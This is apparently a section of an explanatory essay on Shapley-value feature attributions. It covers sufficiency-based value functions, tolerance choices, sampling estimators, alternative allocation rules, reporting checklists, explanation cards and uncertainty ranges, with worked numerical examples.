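Critics who accept the logical definition could abandon Shapley values altogether. Instead, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the Shapley formula and blame the usual choice of v. One of their replacements is

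v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the four-feature example, a coalition scores 1 if it contains the second feature and at least one of the first and fourth. The third feature never changes the score, so we can ignore it and consider only the order in which the other three arrive. If the second feature arrives in the middle or last, it completes a sufficient set and gets the credit. If it arrives first, whichever of the other two arrives next completes the set and gets the credit.

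| Feature | Relevant | Average output as v | Sufficiency as v |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | −0.125 | 1/6 |
| Second | yes | −0.333 | 2/3 |
| Third | no | 0.083 | 0 |
| Fourth | yes | 0 | 1/6 |

These are the same shares as in the beetle example. With this v, adding a feature never lowers a coalition's score, so effects cannot cancel. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature gets zero if and only if it is irrelevant. In the original two-feature example, the first feature alone guarantees the output, so the attributions are (1, 0) whatever the correlation between the features.

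The idea comes from the study of voting. In 1954, Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, a 2025 follow-up by the same three researchers, compares a sufficient set with a winning coalition.

The new v loses some information that the old one keeps. No attribution is ever negative, so the values can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. A coalition that makes the prediction 99.9% certain scores zero, the same as one that provides no information about it. If only the full set of features guarantees the prediction, every feature gets 1/d, the same uninformative equal split that Kumar and colleagues found for products. A guarantee has to hold for every combination of feature values, including those that never occur, so the model's behaviour on those combinations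 can determine which features are relevant.

#### A tolerance for numerical outputs

If the model predicts a number, someone has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same prediction. Létoffé and colleagues use a model with two binary features whose outputs are:

| | Second feature 0 | Second feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First feature 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| First feature 1 | 1 | 1 |

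For the input (1,1), the first feature alone guarantees an output of 1. If v is the average output and all inputs are equally likely, the score is 0.75 with no features known, 1 with only the first known, 1.25 with only the second known and 1 with both known. The first feature therefore gets a Shapley value of zero and the second gets 0.25, which looks perverse. If v instead measures sufficiency and the tolerance is below 0.5, the attributions are (1, 0).

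At a tolerance of exactly 0.5, however, outputs of 1 and 1.5 count as the same, so the second feature becomes sufficient on its own and the attributions change to (0.5, 0.5). Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.5 but treat the two outputs as different, which contradicts their formula. The mistake is easy to correct, but it shows how much the attributions can depend on the tolerance, which the user has to choose.

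#### Testing sufficiency on a sample

The replacement is also harder to compute for some models. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the exact values is NP-hard for certain logical circuits for which the usual averages are tractable. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* therefore describes an estimator that tests sufficiency on a sample of inputs. A coalition counts as sufficient if every sampled input that resembles x on the known features has the same prediction as x. Each test takes time proportional to the number of sampled inputs times the number of features.

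With a small sample and many features, this test is too easy to pass. If no sampled input resembles x on a feature, that feature counts as sufficient because the sample contains no counterexample. The same shortage of matching rows makes simple estimates of the conditional expectation unreliable, and here it can again give every feature equal credit.

The researchers compared their estimator with SHAP on several tabular datasets and on handwritten digits, using the inputs that SHAP itself had sampled. They found essentially no correlation between the two methods' rankings of the most important features. So the choice between the two games matters outside specially constructed functions too. The comparison doesn't show which ranking would help a user more.

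### Changing how the credit is divided

In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) propose changing the allocation rule, which turns the scores v(S) into credits. They describe two families of rules that include the Shapley value. Both families satisfy efficiency, which they consider the only axiom that matters much for explaining models.

Rules in the first family, the Weber set, average each feature's contributions over the orders in which features can be added, and the orders can have any probabilities. The Shapley value gives every order the same probability. Asymmetric Shapley values, which use orders that put causes before effects, also belong to this family.

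The Shapley value divides each interaction in v equally among the features in it, while rules in the second family, the Harsanyi set, may divide it unequally. If the output is the product of two features with values 10 and 0.1, one could divide it in proportion to those values, giving the features 0.99 and 0.01. One could also argue for reversing these shares, since the output is far more sensitive to the second feature. Both rules belong to the Harsanyi set, so membership in it is no reason to prefer either.

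Proportional marginal effects, an alternative already in use, divide the variance of a model's output over a whole population among its features. In the two-feature example, each feature's share is proportional to the explained variance lost when that feature is removed. Removing the first loses 36%, and removing the second, which the model ignores, loses nothing. The first feature therefore gets all of the variance and the second gets none, whereas the Shapley formula gives them 68% and 32%. If the two features were exact copies, removing either one would lose nothing, and the shares would be undefined without a further rule.

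Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that no allocation can correct a poorly chosen v, and they consider the choice of v more important than the choice of allocation. The four-feature classifier supports their view. When v is the average output, the third feature adds something to every coalition that isn't already sufficient. A rule from the Weber set could give that feature zero only if every ordering it used placed the feature after a sufficient set, and choosing such orderings for each input would require already knowing which features were relevant.

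Their own example of a better v uses the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the features are Gaussian with mean zero and correlation 0.8. For the input (1,2), the output is 5. The conditional expectation gives the first feature 0 and the second 4.2. A v based on what they call oblique projections, which allow for dependence differently, gives 2 and 3, which are each feature's own term plus half the product. They regard this as arguably more faithful to the formula. The model is easier to recognise in these numbers, but this v still divides the joint effect equally and so doesn't meet Kumar and colleagues' objection.

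### Reporting the game with the numbers

Defenders of Shapley values can accept nearly all of these examples. A Shapley value describes the game it was computed from, and it is informative to someone who knows that game. On this view, the people in the examples are drawing conclusions about a different game. Sarpong and Commey argue that most reported failures of attribution methods arise in this way. They say that an attribution should change when the baseline changes, and that this change is a failure only if researchers present the result as the one true answer or don't state the baseline.

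A common complaint is that explanation methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey would count this as real disagreement only if the methods explain the same output with the same features, value function and baseline, and if sampling error doesn't account for the difference.

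The reply is sound but demanding for readers. A loan applicant is unlikely to ask how much a feature changes the expected output on average, over all orders in which features can be added. Defenders therefore need to say which ordinary questions the Shapley values of a given game answer.

Two proposals from 2026 try to make this easier. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions, based on the principle that authors should report their assumptions along with the numbers. For the two-feature example, a good report would state that the attributions of 0.5 and 0 divide the gap between an output of 1 and an average of 0.5, and that the missing values came from the whole dataset regardless of the known ones. A reader could then see that the second feature could still be closely related to the output, even though its attribution is zero.

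Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want providers to tell non-experts which conclusions they can draw from an explanation. The provider first proves what holds for the particular model and input, then writes it on a card in plain language. In one example, a decision tree refuses a loan, and the explanation given to the applicant is to save 100 marks. The provider adds on the card that saving more would also work, that the advice fails if the applicant opens a checking account, and that a new job might change the decision.

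Günther and colleagues' card for SHAP shows several explanations, so that readers can see how stable the attributions are, and includes information about whether the attributions are connected to the prediction. They note that such a connection is possible only if the model has no strong interactions, so a card for the product model would have to warn readers against relying on the attributions. They build on a 2025 result that attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models. An accurate card for a complex model may therefore offer little beyond warnings. The three curves above support a similar conclusion.

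Disclosing which inputs an explanation relies on also helps against deception. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave fairly on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. An auditor who knows which inputs were used can at least compare the model's behaviour on them with its behaviour on real cases.

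#### When the distribution is uncertain

Most versions of v depend on a data distribution that people rarely know exactly. One can calculate the attributions for every plausible distribution and report the range. In the two-feature example, suppose each feature is 1 half the time, but the two could be equal in anywhere from 85% to 95% of cases. The second feature's conditional credit then lies between 0.175 and 0.225, while its marginal credit is zero throughout.

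The same calculation can test the four-feature classifier. Suppose the first and second features are each 1 with a probability between 40% and 60%, while the other two stay at 50% and all four are independent. The third feature's credit lies between 0.073 and 0.093, so an irrelevant feature gets credit under all of these distributions. The fourth feature's credit lies between −0.033 and 0.033, so its sign is uncertain. The third always ranks above the fourth, so that part of the refutation doesn't depend on the uniform distribution.

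These ranges are easy to find when the features are binary and independent and few probabilities are uncertain. An attribution then changes linearly with each probability when the others stay fixed, so its highest and lowest values occur with every probability at one end of its interval. Checking every combination of endpoints takes four calculations for two uncertain probabilities and more than a million for twenty. If the features are dependent, the user also has to decide how much the dependence might vary.
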